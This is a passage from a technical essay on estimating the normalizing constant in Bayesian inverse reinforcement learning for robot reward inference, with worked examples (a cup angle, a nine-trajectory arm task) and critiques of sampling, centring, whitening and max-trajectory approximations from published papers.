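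Suppose a robot arm has nine possible trajectories, one for each combination of average height above the tabletop (2, 3 or 4 decimetres) and average distance from an obstacle (also 2, 3 or 4 decimetres). A person wants the arm low and far from the obstacle, cares equally about both, and demonstrates the best trajectory, which has height 2 and distance 4. The table shows the most probable weights on height and distance for different choices of zero point.

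| Calculation | Demonstrated totals | Most probable θ |
|---|---|---|
| Z ignored, height measured from the table | (2, 4) | (0.45, 0.89) |
| Z ignored, height measured from the floor, 7 dm lower | (9, 4) | (0.91, 0.41) |
| Z ignored, both features measured from their averages | (−1, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| Exact, any choice of zero | any of these | (−0.71, 0.71) |

When heights are measured from the table, the robot concludes that the person likes height, even though they showed it the lowest possible trajectory. Measuring from the floor makes height look like the main goal. At β = 1, the table-based wrong answer comes out about 21 times as probable as the right one, and the floor-based wrong answer about 650,000 times as probable. With the exact normalizer, the right answer is 2.6 times as probable as the table-based wrong answer.

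Bıyık and colleagues' experiments with a Fetch robot use features of this kind. The robot must reach a goal while keeping its arm low and away from a box, and the features are the gripper's average distance to the goal, average height and average distance to the box. If these are recorded as plain distances, none of them can be negative, so the most probable weights when Z is ignored cannot be negative either. The robot would correctly learn to stay away from the box, but it would also learn to stay high and away from the goal. Recording a distance as a negative number would not help, because its weight would change sign too.

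In Bıyık and colleagues' user study, 15 people each trained the robot with both Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, using five demonstrations, and the combined method, using one demonstration and 15 comparisons. After training on demonstrations alone, the robot often did not try to reach the goal. Bıyık and colleagues attributed this to overfitting, because the learned reward gave too much weight to avoiding the box, and in one test layout the box was closer to the robot than it had been in training. Many participants also found the arm hard to steer. Omitting the normalizer could have the same effect, because the weight on avoiding the box would then depend on the demonstrations' absolute distance from it, not on whether the person had gone out of their way to avoid it. The study did not test a version with the normalizer, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

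Ignoring Z may also explain a result from Bıyık and colleagues' simulations. Starting from three demonstrations instead of one slowed learning on the Fetch task, though it helped in a lunar landing game and, early on, in a driving simulator. They attribute the slowdown to low-quality demonstrations, which concentrate the belief in the wrong place. But the demonstrations came from an optimizer that used the true reward, and ignoring Z would concentrate the belief around S/‖S‖ even if every demonstration were perfect. Their low β of 0.02 limits the effect of either problem by keeping the initial belief broad, so the comparisons can still correct it.

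### What centring and whitening repair

Much of this error is easy to remove. To see which part, let m be the average of the feature totals over all possible trajectories and C their covariance matrix, which records how widely each feature varies and how the features vary together. The average of exp(βθ·Φ) over trajectories expands as

1 + βθ·m + (β²/2) × (average of (θ·Φ)²) + …

Taking the logarithm and collecting powers of β gives

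log Z(θ) = log|Ξ| + βθ·m + (β²/2) θᵀCθ + terms in β³ and higher

where |Ξ| is the number of trajectories, or their volume if they are continuous. The term log|Ξ| is the same for every θ and cancels.

Only the term βθ·m depends on the choice of zero. Centring, or subtracting m from every trajectory's feature totals, removes it. This leaves the exact posterior unchanged, because shifting all the totals by the same amount multiplies the numerator of the likelihood and Z(θ) by the same factor. It changes only the error from ignoring Z. In the nine-trajectory example at β = 1, with heights measured from the table, Z(θ) varies by a factor of about 4,800 as θ turns through a full circle. After centring, it varies by about 1 per cent.

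The remaining quadratic term depends on the spread of the features. In the example, both features have the same spread and are uncorrelated, so θᵀCθ is equal for all unit vectors. Changing the units of only one feature breaks this equality. If the designer records height in centimetres and distance in decimetres, the centred demonstration becomes (−10, 1), and the robot that ignores Z infers weights proportional to (−10, 1). The person's real weights in these units are proportional to (−1, 10), since a centimetre matters a tenth as much to them as a decimetre.

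Whitening corrects for the spread by replacing the centred totals Φ − m with C^(−1/2)(Φ − m), which have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. For weight vectors of length 1 on the whitened features, the quadratic term is always β²/2, so it cancels. In terms of the original features, the most probable weights are proportional to C⁻¹(Φ̄ − m), where Φ̄ is the average of the demonstrated totals. In the example, this gives the correct result, (−1, 10).

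Unlike centring, whitening changes the prior. Requiring unit weights on whitened features assumes that every candidate reward varies equally across the possible trajectories, which differs from a flat prior over unit weights in the original units. The new prior may well be better, since the original depended on the choice of units, such as centimetres or decimetres, but adopting it is a modelling decision. To keep the original prior, a designer can centre the features and then subtract K(β²/2)θᵀCθ from the log posterior, which corrects the same term directly.

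Adding the quadratic correction directly is safe only at low β. For the cup shown exactly horizontal at β = 1, the exact belief in horizontal is 95.0 per cent. Centring alone gives 99.1 per cent, and adding the quadratic correction gives 90.4. At β = 5, the exact belief is over 99.9 per cent, but the corrected belief is almost zero. The correction grows with β², whereas the true log Z can grow no faster than β times the highest centred reward. The correction is reasonable while β times the standard deviation of the reward across trajectories is around one or less. For the horizontal cup at β = 5, that product is about 11.

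Whitening also works less well as β rises, though without such a collapse. It equalizes the averages and spreads, but at high β the normalizer depends mostly on the best trajectories, and the best attainable reward can still differ between directions. In the nine-trajectory example, the centred normalizer varies by 1 per cent at β = 1 but by a factor of 2.8 at β = 5.

Ignoring Z takes almost no computation. The robot adds up the demonstrated features once to get S, and each Metropolis–Hastings step then computes a single product, θ·S. Centring and whitening also require m and C, but neither depends on θ, so the robot can estimate both once, before inference begins, from trajectories sampled uniformly from Ξ. These estimates are ordinary averages and converge quickly. With whitened features, 1,000 samples and three demonstrations at β = 1, the error in m typically shifts the log posterior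 at a given θ by about 0.1.

Hoegerman and Losey found that ignoring the normalizer, by setting Z(θ) = 1, was the least accurate method in all three of their simulated tasks. They do not describe centring the features, which include the distance a box moves and the length of the arm's path, so their comparison does not show how much of the error centring would have removed.

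## How well can random sampling estimate the normalizer?

The uniform samples that centre and whiten the features can also estimate Z(θ) itself, at any β. Hoegerman and Losey define the sampled normalizer by drawing N trajectories uniformly at random from Ξ and averaging their exponentiated rewards:

Z_mean(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ exp(βR(ξᵢ,θ))

Multiplying this average by V, the volume of trajectory space (or the number of trajectories, if it is finite), gives an estimate of Z(θ). V is unknown for a real robot arm, but it cancels because it is the same for every θ, as the length π/2 did for the cup.

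### The error of one sample

To see how large N must be, fix θ and write Z_β for the normalizer at rationality β. Draw one trajectory ξ uniformly and let X = V·exp(βR(ξ,θ)). Its mean is

E[X] = V × (1/V) ∫ exp(βR) dξ = Z_β

so the estimate is unbiased, whatever N is. Squaring the exponential doubles β, which gives

E[X²] = V² × (1/V) ∫ exp(2βR) dξ = V·Z_2β

The relative variance v is the variance divided by the square of the mean:

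v = V·Z_2β / Z_β² − 1

Averaging N independent samples divides this by N, so the relative standard deviation of Z_mean is √(v/N).

If a person with reward parameters θ chose evenly among a fraction f of all trajectories and never used the rest, v would be 1/f − 1. The number of samples needed therefore grows roughly in inverse proportion to the fraction of trajectories the person uses.

For the cup robot with θ = 0 (horizontal), the integrals give

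v = (5πβ/4) × (1 + e^(−5πβ/2)) / (1 − e^(−5πβ/2)) − 1

The upright hypothesis has the same formula with β/5 in place of β, because its reward falls a fifth as steeply.

| β | Relative standard deviation, horizontal, N = 10 | Relative standard deviation, upright, N = 10 | Samples for 10% accuracy, horizontal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 104 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.14 | 293 |
| 5 | 1.37 | 0.54 | 1,864 |

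The errors at β = 5 are also lopsided. The lowest of ten random angles is typically about 0.1 radians, which makes Z_mean roughly a third of the true average. Occasionally an angle lands almost exactly at zero, and Z_mean is then nearly four times too large. The estimate is unbiased only because the rare large overestimates balance the common smaller underestimates, so unbiasedness is little help when a robot draws only one set of samples.

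One angle is an easy case. Suppose instead that the trajectory consists of ten cup angles, each free to vary independently and each rewarded like the horizontal cup at β = 1. The exponential of the total reward is then a product of ten factors, so 1 + v is also a product: 3.93¹⁰ ≈ 880,000. Ten per cent accuracy requires about 88 million samples. At β = 5 it requires nearly 10¹⁵. (In this artificial case one could multiply ten separate integrals and get the exact answer, but a real arm's joints and obstacles don't separate like that.)

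Uniform sampling works well when the reward differs little between trajectories. At low β, v is approximately β² times the variance of the reward over Ξ. If β times the reward's standard deviation is one, a few hundred samples give an accuracy of about 10 per cent. The quadratic correction from the previous section is also reasonable in this range, so sampling is most dependable where a method that needs less computation already works fairly well.

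### An unbiased normalizer gives a biased likelihood

The likelihood contains Z(θ)^(−K), not Z(θ). The function x^(−K) is convex for positive x, and Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average:

E[Z_mean^(−K)] ≥ (E[Z_mean])^(−K)

Underestimates of the normalizer inflate the likelihood more than overestimates deflate it. If Z_mean is equally likely to be 20 per cent too low or 20 per cent too high, the average of 1/Z_mean is 4 per cent too large for one demonstration, and the average of Z_mean^(−10) is 4.7 times the correct value for ten demonstrations.

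For small errors, the average inflation factor is approximately 1 + K(K+1)v/(2N). The inflation does harm only because v depends on θ, so it differs between rewards. With 1,000 samples and ten demonstrations of the cup at β = 1, it is about 16 per cent for the horizontal reward and 1 per cent for the upright one. On average over sample sets, the method is biased towards the reward with the narrower peak because its normalizer is harder to estimate.

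For any single set of samples, the random error matters more. The error in the log likelihood has a standard deviation of about K√(v/N), which is 0.54 for the horizontal hypothesis. Reducing it to 0.1 takes 100K²v samples, or about 29,000. The number of samples needed grows with the square of the number of demonstrations, because each demonstration adds another copy of the same error.

### Importance sampling

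Most uniform samples from a large trajectory space are wasted on behaviour that nobody would choose. Importance sampling draws from another distribution q that favours useful trajectories, then divides each term by its density under q to correct for the uneven sampling:

Z(θ) = ∫ (exp(βR(ξ,θ)) / q(ξ)) q(ξ) dξ ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ exp(βR(ξᵢ,θ)) / q(ξᵢ), with ξᵢ drawn from q

With q = 1/V, this is V·Z_mean again. The estimate remains unbiased for any q that gives every trajectory in Ξ a positive density. Its relative variance per sample is

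v = ∫ P(ξ|θ)² / q(ξ) dξ − 1

which is zero when q(ξ) = P(ξ|θ). Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, give this as the ideal choice, with q proportional to exp(βR). It is also unattainable, because computing that density means dividing by Z(θ). In practice q can only approximate it.

Bayesian inference needs the normalizer at many values of θ, and a sampler that is ideal for one reward can be much worse than uniform sampling for another. In the cup example at β = 1, suppose q is the exact distribution of angles for a person who wants the cup horizontal. One sample then gives Z exactly for the horizontal hypothesis. For the upright hypothesis, v is 116, compared with 0.20 for uniform sampling, so the robot needs almost 600 times as many samples. This is because few samples land near the upright angle, and those few receive very large weights.

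Mixing distributions limits how large v can get. If half the samples come from the horizontal distribution and half from the uniform one, and every weight uses the average of the two densities, v is at most 1 for the horizontal cup and 1.4 for the upright cup. In general, 1 + v for an equal mixture of k distributions is at most k times its value for the best member. If the best member is nearly ideal, the mixture can need many times as many samples as that member would alone, but the total stays small when there are only a few distributions. For the upright cup, 10 per cent accuracy takes about 20 uniform samples and at most 140 from the mixture.

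### Choosing where to sample

Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used importance sampling to remove the need for a model of the robot's surroundings. Their method searches for a distribution over trajectories that stays as close as possible to a baseline Q while roughly matching the demonstrated feature totals. The solution has a familiar form:

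P(ξ|θ) = Q(ξ) exp(θ·Φ(ξ)) / Z(θ)

Z(θ) = Σ Q(ξ) exp(θ·Φ(ξ)), summed over all trajectories

The probability of a trajectory ξ under the baseline is D(ξ)U(ξ), where D(ξ) is the probability of its state transitions and U(ξ) is the probability of its actions. If the robot collects samples by following some policy π, their probability is D(ξ)π(ξ). Dividing the first probability by the second cancels D(ξ) and leaves the weight U(ξ)/π(ξ). The robot can compute this weight because it depends only on how the robot picks actions, so it can estimate the normalizer without knowing the transition probabilities.

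In two of the three tests by Boularias and colleagues, π chose actions uniformly. One of these used a 50 × 50 grid with trajectories of 100 steps, which allows 4¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁶⁰ action sequences. They recovered a reward similar to the expert's from ten demonstrations and only ten sampled trajectories. The estimate of the normalizer may still have been inaccurate, because they judged each reward by how well its optimal policy performed, and many inaccurate rewards lead to the same good policy. Estimating a posterior is much more demanding because it requires the correct relative probabilities of different rewards.

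Sampling near the demonstrations is an obvious improvement if people demonstrate good behaviour. *Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation* (Kalakrishnan, Pastor and colleagues, 2013) took this approach for robot arms. Its method only requires each demonstration to be better than nearby trajectories, not the best overall. According to Finn and colleagues, both this paper and *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Spaces with Path Integrals* (Aghasadeghi and Bretl, 2011) suggested dropping the importance weights.

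Without the weights, the average converges to ∫ exp(βR)q dξ instead of Z(θ). Using it as the normalizer amounts to assuming that the person chose mainly among trajectories that are likely under q.

A one-dimensional example shows the effect on the inferred reward. Let a trajectory be a single number x with reward −wx²/2, and let β = 1. A noisily rational person then produces a bell curve with variance σ² = 1/w. The robot draws samples from a wider bell curve around the same centre, with variance τ², and averages exp(−wx²/2) without weights. With many samples this average approaches 1/√(1 + wτ²). The average log likelihood of the demonstrations is therefore

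−wσ²/2 + ½ log(1 + wτ²)

and setting its derivative to zero gives

w = 1/σ² − 1/τ²

The correct value of w is 1/σ². If the samples have twice the variance of the demonstrations, the inferred preference is half as strong as it should be. If they have the same variance, w = 0 and the robot concludes that the person doesn't care about x. More samples do not help, because the average converges to the wrong quantity.

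Finn and colleagues found an error in the same direction when they tested their method on a simulated point mass with known behaviour. Without importance weights, the learned trajectories had about the right mean but much too large a variance. Adding the weights brought the trajectories close to the true distribution, even when the program had to estimate the density of the demonstrations.

### Guided cost learning

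The best place to sample depends on the reward, which the robot does not yet know. Finn and colleagues deal with this by improving the sampler and the reward together. In their method, called guided cost learning, the robot starts with a controller that either acts randomly or imitates the average demonstration. It then repeats three steps:

- Run the controller a few times and add the resulting trajectories to all the earlier ones.
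- Adjust the reward to make the demonstrations more likely, using the whole collection to estimate the normalizer.
- Adjust the controller to earn more of the new reward, while limiting how far its behaviour can move in one update.

The controller's objective also includes a term that rewards randomness, which brings the distribution of its trajectories closer to the ideal, exp(βR)/Z. A controller trained only to maximize reward would collapse onto a single trajectory. In the point-mass test without this term, the learned behaviour had the right mean but no variance. Because the samples come from a series of controllers, each sample's weight uses its average density over all of them, as in the mixture above.

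The method taught a two-armed PR2 research robot to put a plate in a dish rack with a 100 per cent success rate, using 90 samples. Relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning, given 100 samples from a fixed distribution, never succeeded. In a second task, the robot poured almonds from one cup into another, and 84.7 per cent landed in the second cup, compared with 10 per cent for the older method. In simulation, giving the older methods more samples generally did not improve them, because the extra samples came from the same unsuitable distribution.

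These results are about the controllers, though, and the learned rewards were less good. When Finn and colleagues trained a new controller from scratch on the learned pouring reward, only 34 per cent of the almonds reached the cup. They attribute this to the sampling, which explains the demonstrations only locally. Errors in the reward can go uncorrected in regions that were never sampled. This may be acceptable for a robot that only has to pour almonds, because it can keep the controller and discard the reward, but it is a serious limitation for reward inference.

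### Samples from planners

Later methods replace the learned controller with a planner. Kurzer, Bitzer and Zöllner (2022), in *Learning Reward Models for Cooperative Trajectory Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, plan for several cars at once with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out many action sequences and estimates the return Q from each first action. A planner normally picks the best action, but then its trajectories have no usable density to divide by. Their planner therefore picks each action with probability proportional to exp(cQ), where c is a constant tuned by experiment, and the product of these probabilities along a trajectory gives q(ξ). The probabilities cover only the actions that the search explored, and with continuous actions that set is random, so the weights are approximate.

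*Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti, 2025) does not use a density. At each iteration, its algorithm computes the optimal trajectory for the current reward and adds it to the set of alternatives. The normalizer is the unweighted sum of exp(R) over the demonstration and those alternatives. An early reward estimate might send the arm through an obstacle. That trajectory is informative because the demonstrator avoided it, and random variations on the demonstration seldom contain such large errors.

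For a simulated seven-joint arm with 37 features, the new method used 14 sampled trajectories in total and ran for 22 seconds. Aghasadeghi and Bretl's method, which Mehrdad and colleagues reimplemented, used 55 trajectories and ran for 51 seconds. Under the true reward, the new method's trajectory had a cost 14 per cent higher than the optimal one on the original task and twice the optimal cost after the obstacles and the goal had moved.

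In the arm experiment, the algorithm kept only the latest alternative trajectory, so its normalizer had two terms and each update compared the demonstration with that one alternative. A sum this short cannot estimate an integral over all trajectories. The method works by choosing a hard comparison each time, and it accepts an update only if the planned trajectory moves closer to the demonstration in cost or features.

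All of these methods, from Boularias and colleagues onwards, return one reward instead of a posterior. That makes sampling easier, because q only has to suit the current θ. But it also means the final samples may estimate the normalizer poorly for rewards far from the fitted one, so a designer cannot simply reuse them for Metropolis–Hastings. A reasonable adaptation would train samplers for several values of θ spread across the prior, pool their trajectories with mixture weights, and use the pool for the whole posterior.

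### When every sample is worse than the demonstration

Small sample sets can also make the likelihood grow without bound. With samples ξ₁ to ξ_N and one demonstration ξ_D, the estimated likelihood is proportional to

exp(βR(ξ_D,θ)) / Z_mean(θ) = N / Σᵢ exp(−β(R(ξ_D,θ) − R(ξᵢ,θ)))

If the demonstration earns more reward than every sample, all the exponents in the sum are negative. Doubling the reward doubles them, and the sum shrinks towards zero. The algorithm can then improve its score without limit by scaling up the reward.

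For linear rewards, some reward can grow in this way exactly when the demonstrations' average feature totals lie outside the convex hull of the samples' totals, the smallest convex region that contains them. Good demonstrations have feature totals at or near the edge of what is attainable, so the hull of a small sample seldom contains their average.

The estimate fails quickly in the cup example. Suppose the person holds the cup at 0.1 radians and the robot uses the two fixed samples from before, π/8 and 3π/8. The table gives the likelihood of the demonstration under the horizontal hypothesis, as a density per radian. Raising β has the same effect as scaling up the reward.

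| β | Exact | Two samples | Two samples plus the demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.03 | 5.40 | 1.55 |
| 2 | 3.68 | 23.8 | 1.81 |
| 5 | 2.05 | 1,918 | 1.91 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 2.9 million | 1.91 |

The exact likelihood peaks at β = 2, because a more rational person would have held the cup closer to horizontal. If the normalizer is estimated from two random samples, the likelihood instead rises exponentially with β.

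Adding the demonstration to the sample set prevents this. The sum then includes a term equal to exp(0) = 1, so the ratio above can never exceed the number of samples. When Finn and colleagues updated the reward from small batches, they found that the objective often became unbounded without this addition. They fit a Gaussian to the demonstrations and use its density to weight them.

The repair is only partial. The last column shows that the likelihood is now bounded but still increases with β, so the robot would infer that the person is far more rational than they were. The samples cannot determine the scale, so it has to come from a prior on the size of the reward or from fixing both β and the length of θ.

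### Fixed or fresh samples

A Metropolis–Hastings program can draw its N trajectories once and reuse them for every θ, or draw new ones at every step. Hoegerman and Losey's pseudocode is compatible with both, but the two options give different posteriors.

With a fixed set of trajectories, Z_mean(θ) is an ordinary function of θ, so the chain samples correctly from a posterior in which Z_mean replaces Z. The errors at two neighbouring values of θ are almost the same, since they come from the same trajectories, and they largely cancel in the ratio. The errors at values further apart do not cancel, and running the chain longer will not remove them. Repeating the inference with a few different sets shows how much the answer depends on which trajectories were drawn.

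Estimating the normalizer from fresh samples at each step multiplies the acceptance ratio by a random error. Alquier and colleagues (2016) call this kind of algorithm noisy Monte Carlo. The errors do not average out over thousands of steps, because the acceptance probability cannot exceed one and so errors in opposite directions have unequal effects.

Suppose two hypotheses have exact posterior odds of 4 to 1, and at each step the estimate doubles or halves the acceptance ratio with equal probability. From the less probable hypothesis, the ratio is 8 or 2, so the chain always moves. From the more probable one, the ratio is 1/2 or 1/8, so the chain moves with an average probability of 0.31 instead of 0.25. The long-run odds are therefore 3.2 to 1, which gives the more probable hypothesis a probability of 76 per cent instead of 80. A fixed set of samples with the same error would give 89 or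 67 per cent, depending on the draw.

When θ is continuous and the steps are small, the flattening follows a simple rule. Let the error in the log acceptance ratio be normally distributed with standard deviation s. The chain then samples approximately from the true posterior raised to the power

2g / (½ + g), where g = exp(s²/2) × Pr(a standard normal variable is below −s)

The power is 1 when s = 0, 0.69 when s = 1 and 0.50 when s = 2. With ten demonstrations, s = 1 corresponds to an error of only 7 per cent in each estimate of Z. Under a flat prior, the robot is then about as confident after ten demonstrations as it should be after seven.

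In one variant, the chain keeps the estimate for its current θ until it accepts a new one, and draws fresh samples only for the proposal. If we treat θ and its sample set as a single state, the acceptance ratio is exact. Averaging over the sample sets shows that the chain samples from a posterior with E[Z_mean^(−K)] in place of Z^(−K). Here the bias from Jensen's inequality has its full effect. In the earlier example with 1,000 samples and ten demonstrations, it shifts the odds by about 15 per cent towards the horizontal cup. The chain can also get stuck for a long time at a θ whose normalizer it has badly underestimated.

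### What sampling costs

A fixed set of trajectories is stable, and for a linear reward it also takes little computation. The robot simulates each trajectory once and stores its feature totals Φ(ξᵢ), along with its density if it uses importance weights. For each new θ, it computes the N products θ·Φ(ξᵢ), exponentiates them and takes the average. Subtracting the largest exponent before exponentiating, and adding it back after taking the logarithm, prevents overflow at high β.

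Reusing one set of 1,000 sampled trajectories, with four features, for 10,000 Metropolis–Hastings steps requires 40 million multiplications and 10 million exponentials, which takes about a second on a laptop. If simulating one trajectory takes 10 milliseconds, preparing the set takes 10 seconds. Drawing 1,000 fresh trajectories for each proposal would require 10 million simulations, which would take about 28 hours.

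A neural-network reward has no fixed feature totals to store. The robot can still reuse the simulated trajectories, but it has to run the network on every state of every trajectory whenever θ changes. With 1,000 trajectories of 100 states each, that is 100,000 evaluations for each new θ.

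## When can the best trajectory stand in for all the others?

Random sampling becomes unreliable at high β because the trajectories near the best one supply almost the whole integral and most samples miss them. Hoegerman and Losey's third class of shortcut finds the best trajectory with a planner, a program that searches for high-reward behaviour, and uses its value in place of the integral:

Z_max(θ) = max exp(βR(ξ′,θ)), taken over all ξ′ in Ξ

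### The likelihood measures regret

Write R*(θ) for the reward of the best trajectory under θ, so that Z_max(θ) = exp(βR*(θ)). Dividing the numerator of the likelihood by Z_max and taking the logarithm gives

β(R(ξ,θ) − R*(θ)) = −β × regret(ξ,θ)

where the regret is how much less reward ξ earns than the best trajectory for the same θ. With several demonstrations the regrets add up. Under a flat prior, the most probable θ is therefore the one that gives the demonstrations the least total regret.

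Approximating the normalizer with the best trajectory keeps the calibration that a robot loses when it ignores the normalizer. Adding the same amount to every trajectory's reward also raises the best trajectory's reward by that amount, so the regret stays the same.

Hoegerman and Losey motivate Z_max by pointing out that it keeps the result at or below one. It does, because regret is never negative, but a probability model also has to add up to one over all trajectories. With Z_max the total is

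W(θ) = Z(θ)/Z_max(θ) = ∫ exp(−β × regret(ξ′,θ)) dξ′

W(θ) measures how much of the trajectory space is nearly as good as the best trajectory. The exact log likelihood is

log P(ξ|θ) = −β × regret(ξ,θ) − log W(θ)

and Z_max leaves out the last term. If W is the same for every θ, the omission has no effect. In the cup example at β = 1, W is almost four times as large for the upright reward as for the horizontal one, which is why Z_max gave only a quarter of the true ratio.

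### Height, dimension and curvature

The usual justification for Z_max is the Laplace approximation, which estimates an integral from the height and the curvature of its peak. Suppose a trajectory has d free variables, the reward is smooth, and the best trajectory ξ* is not at the edge of the allowed range. The slope of the reward is zero at ξ*, so the first correction to the peak value is quadratic:

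R(ξ,θ) ≈ R*(θ) − ½(ξ − ξ*)ᵀ H(θ) (ξ − ξ*)

H(θ) is the Hessian of −R at ξ*, a matrix of second derivatives that records how steeply the reward falls in each direction. Substituting this into the normalizer leaves a Gaussian integral, which has a closed form:

Z(θ) ≈ exp(βR*(θ)) × (2π/β)^(d/2) / √|H(θ)|

log Z(θ) ≈ βR*(θ) + (d/2) log(2π/β) − ½ log|H(θ)|

Z_max keeps only βR*(θ), the height of the peak. The middle term depends only on the dimension and β, so it cancels when both are fixed. The determinant |H(θ)| measures the sharpness of the peak, and it cancels only if it is the same for every θ.

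There are problems where it is. Suppose a robot chooses a position x on a line and trades off staying near 0 against staying near 1:

R(x,w) = −(1 − w)x² − w(x − 1)² = −(x − w)² − w(1 − w)

The weight w moves the peak and changes its height, but the curvature is always 2. The regret is (x − w)², so if x can take any value, Z_max gives the exact posterior. This depends on the two weights adding up to one. If the designer requires the weight vector to have length one, the curvature varies between 2 and 2.83, and the likelihood ratio for each demonstration can be wrong by up to 19 per cent.

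Small differences in curvature multiply when a trajectory has many variables. For the seven-joint arm with 20 timesteps, d is 140. If one reward has 10 per cent more curvature than another in every direction, √|H| is larger by a factor of 1.1⁷⁰, or about 790. Z_max leaves out that factor once for every demonstration.

For the cup, both best angles are at the edge of the range, where the reward's slope is not zero, so the Gaussian formula does not apply. The integrand falls off exponentially from the edge, and Z is approximately Z_max divided by the product of β and the slope. The two slopes are 5 and 1, so using Z_max alone leaves a factor of 5 out of the ratio of the two normalizers. Including this factor changes the belief in horizontal at s = 0 and β = 1 from 82.8 to 96.0 per cent, close to the exact 95.0.

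### Does the error vanish as β grows?

Hoegerman and Losey state in Proposition 3 that the error from Z_max converges to zero as β → ∞. Their proof replaces the integral with a finite sum over the best trajectory and N others, all strictly worse. As β grows, the best trajectory's term dominates the sum, so W tends to one for every θ and the error tends to zero.

That is correct for a finite set with a single best trajectory. But in a continuous space there are trajectories arbitrarily close to the best one, and a finite sum only approximates the integral if its points are closer together than the width of the peak. The peak narrows as β grows, so N has to grow too. With 101 evenly spaced cup angles, the sum gives W(π/2)/W(0) ≈ 3.9 at β = 1, close to the true 4.0. At β = 100 it gives 1.3, while the true ratio is 5. The computed ratio approaches one, as proved, because the points are too far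 apart for the sum to approximate the integral.

The error in the belief can still vanish, for a different reason. The exact log odds between two candidate rewards are

β(regret(ξ,θ₂) − regret(ξ,θ₁)) + log(W(θ₂)/W(θ₁))

If the regrets differ, the first term grows in proportion to β, while the second levels off or grows only like log β. The exact belief and the Z_max belief therefore approach certainty in the same answer as β increases, and the missing factor barely changes a probability that is already close to zero or one.

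When the regrets are equal, no difference in regret outweighs the factor that Z_max leaves out. In the cup example this happens at s = π/12, or 15 degrees, where the regret is 5π/12 under both hypotheses, so using Z_max gives a belief in horizontal of 50 per cent whatever β is. The exact belief is 73.5 per cent at β = 0.5 and 79.8 per cent at β = 1, and it tends to 5/6, or 83.3 per cent, as β increases, so the error at this angle grows with β.

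The range of affected angles shrinks as β grows. Once β is large, the exact switching angle exceeds 15 degrees by about 15.4/β degrees, so evenly spread demonstrations rarely fall between the two. At high β, demonstrations from a noisily rational person fall in this gap even less often. Among people who want the cup horizontal, the share who show an angle in the gap drops from about 18 per cent at β = 1 to 0.1 per cent at β = 5.

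This depends on the two hypotheses having different best trajectories. If they share one, a more rational person moves closer to the optimum of both, and the two regrets shrink together. Let R = −a·x², where a is either 1 or 4 and the best x is zero in both cases. The exact odds of a = 4 against a = 1 are

2 × exp(−3βx²)

Z_max omits the factor of 2, so it never makes a = 4 more probable than a = 1. Raising β doesn't help, because the typical size of x² shrinks as 1/β and the distribution of βx² stays the same. If people with a = 1 and a = 4 are equally common, the exact method identifies the right value from one demonstration 66 per cent of the time, at any β. Using Z_max gives the right value 50 per cent of the time, regardless of the number of demonstrations.

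A finite set can have the same problem if several trajectories tie for best. In the earlier example with nine trajectories, the person demonstrated the one that was both lowest and farthest from the obstacle. It has zero regret under every θ that gives height a negative weight and distance a positive one, so using Z_max makes all the rewards in that quarter of the circle equally likely, including those at its ends. One end is the reward that penalizes height and ignores distance. Three trajectories tie for best under that reward, so the exact probability of the demonstrated one tends to 1/3 as β → ∞. It tends to 1 under a reward that penalizes height and rewards distance equally.

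When θ varies continuously and changes the best trajectory, using Z_max shifts the posterior's peak by an amount proportional to 1/β. The posterior's width is proportional to 1/√(Kβ), so the shift relative to that width grows as √(K/β). A β that is high enough for three demonstrations may therefore be too low for three hundred.

### The maximum against a finite sample

Hoegerman and Losey state in Proposition 4 that, as β → ∞, the posterior from Z_max is at least as accurate as the one from Z_mean. They argue that Z_max converges to the ideal, while Z_mean need not, because a finite sample can miss the best trajectory.

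This comparison holds at most cup angles. With ten random samples, the switching angle for Z_mean stays about 5 degrees too high on average, however large β becomes, because the lowest sample usually lies well above zero. The error in the switching angle for Z_max falls towards zero as β grows.

At 15 degrees, however, sampling has a lower average error than Z_max when β is large. As β grows, the highest-reward sample for each hypothesis dominates Z_mean, so the belief in horizontal tends to one or zero. It tends to one if five times the lowest sample's distance from 0 exceeds the highest sample's distance from π/2. For uniform samples, this has a probability of exactly 5/6, whatever N is. The error from sampling therefore tends to 16.7 percentage points with probability 5/6 and 83.3 points otherwise, an average of 27.8 points, compared with 33.3 points in every run for Z_max.

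A designer would rarely choose a method for this reason. The order of the limits matters more in practice. Proposition 4 holds N fixed while β grows, but a real task has a particular β, and at that β more samples always reduce the error of Z_mean. The error of Z_max is fixed, and the robot can remove it only by estimating W(θ).

### Why flat rewards look best

The missing sharpness term does the most harm when the robot has to learn how strongly a person cares about something. Take R = −a·x² again, with a now any positive number. The exact likelihood of K demonstrations satisfies

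log P(D|a) = (K/2) log(βa/π) − βa Σxᵢ²

The second term measures fit and falls as a grows, because a sharper reward penalizes the same deviations more. The first term rises with a, because a sharper reward concentrates the probability near zero, making demonstrations there more likely. Their sum is largest at a = 1/(2β × average xᵢ²).

Z_max keeps only the second term, which is highest at a = 0. Suppose the true value is 2, β = 1, and the average of xᵢ² equals its expected value of 0.25. With a flat prior on a, the posteriors are:

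| Demonstrations | Exact: peak | Exact: mean | Z_max: peak | Z_max: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 2.04 | 0 | 0.04 |

Each extra demonstration makes the robot more certain that the person is indifferent to x, even though the person keeps x close to zero every time.

The same thing happens with any linear reward. Shrinking θ shrinks every regret by the same factor, which raises the likelihood under Z_max unless the regret is already zero. At θ = 0 every trajectory earns zero, so there is no regret and the likelihood is one, its maximum. The exact normalizer gives this reward a lower likelihood, because someone with no preferences would choose evenly among all trajectories. Ignoring the normalizer produces the opposite bias, towards longer weight vectors.

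*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) restricts θ to unit length because β has no definite meaning until the length of θ is fixed. Multiplying θ by a constant and dividing β by the same constant leaves the noisily rational model unchanged. Fixing the length also stops Z_max from shrinking θ to zero.

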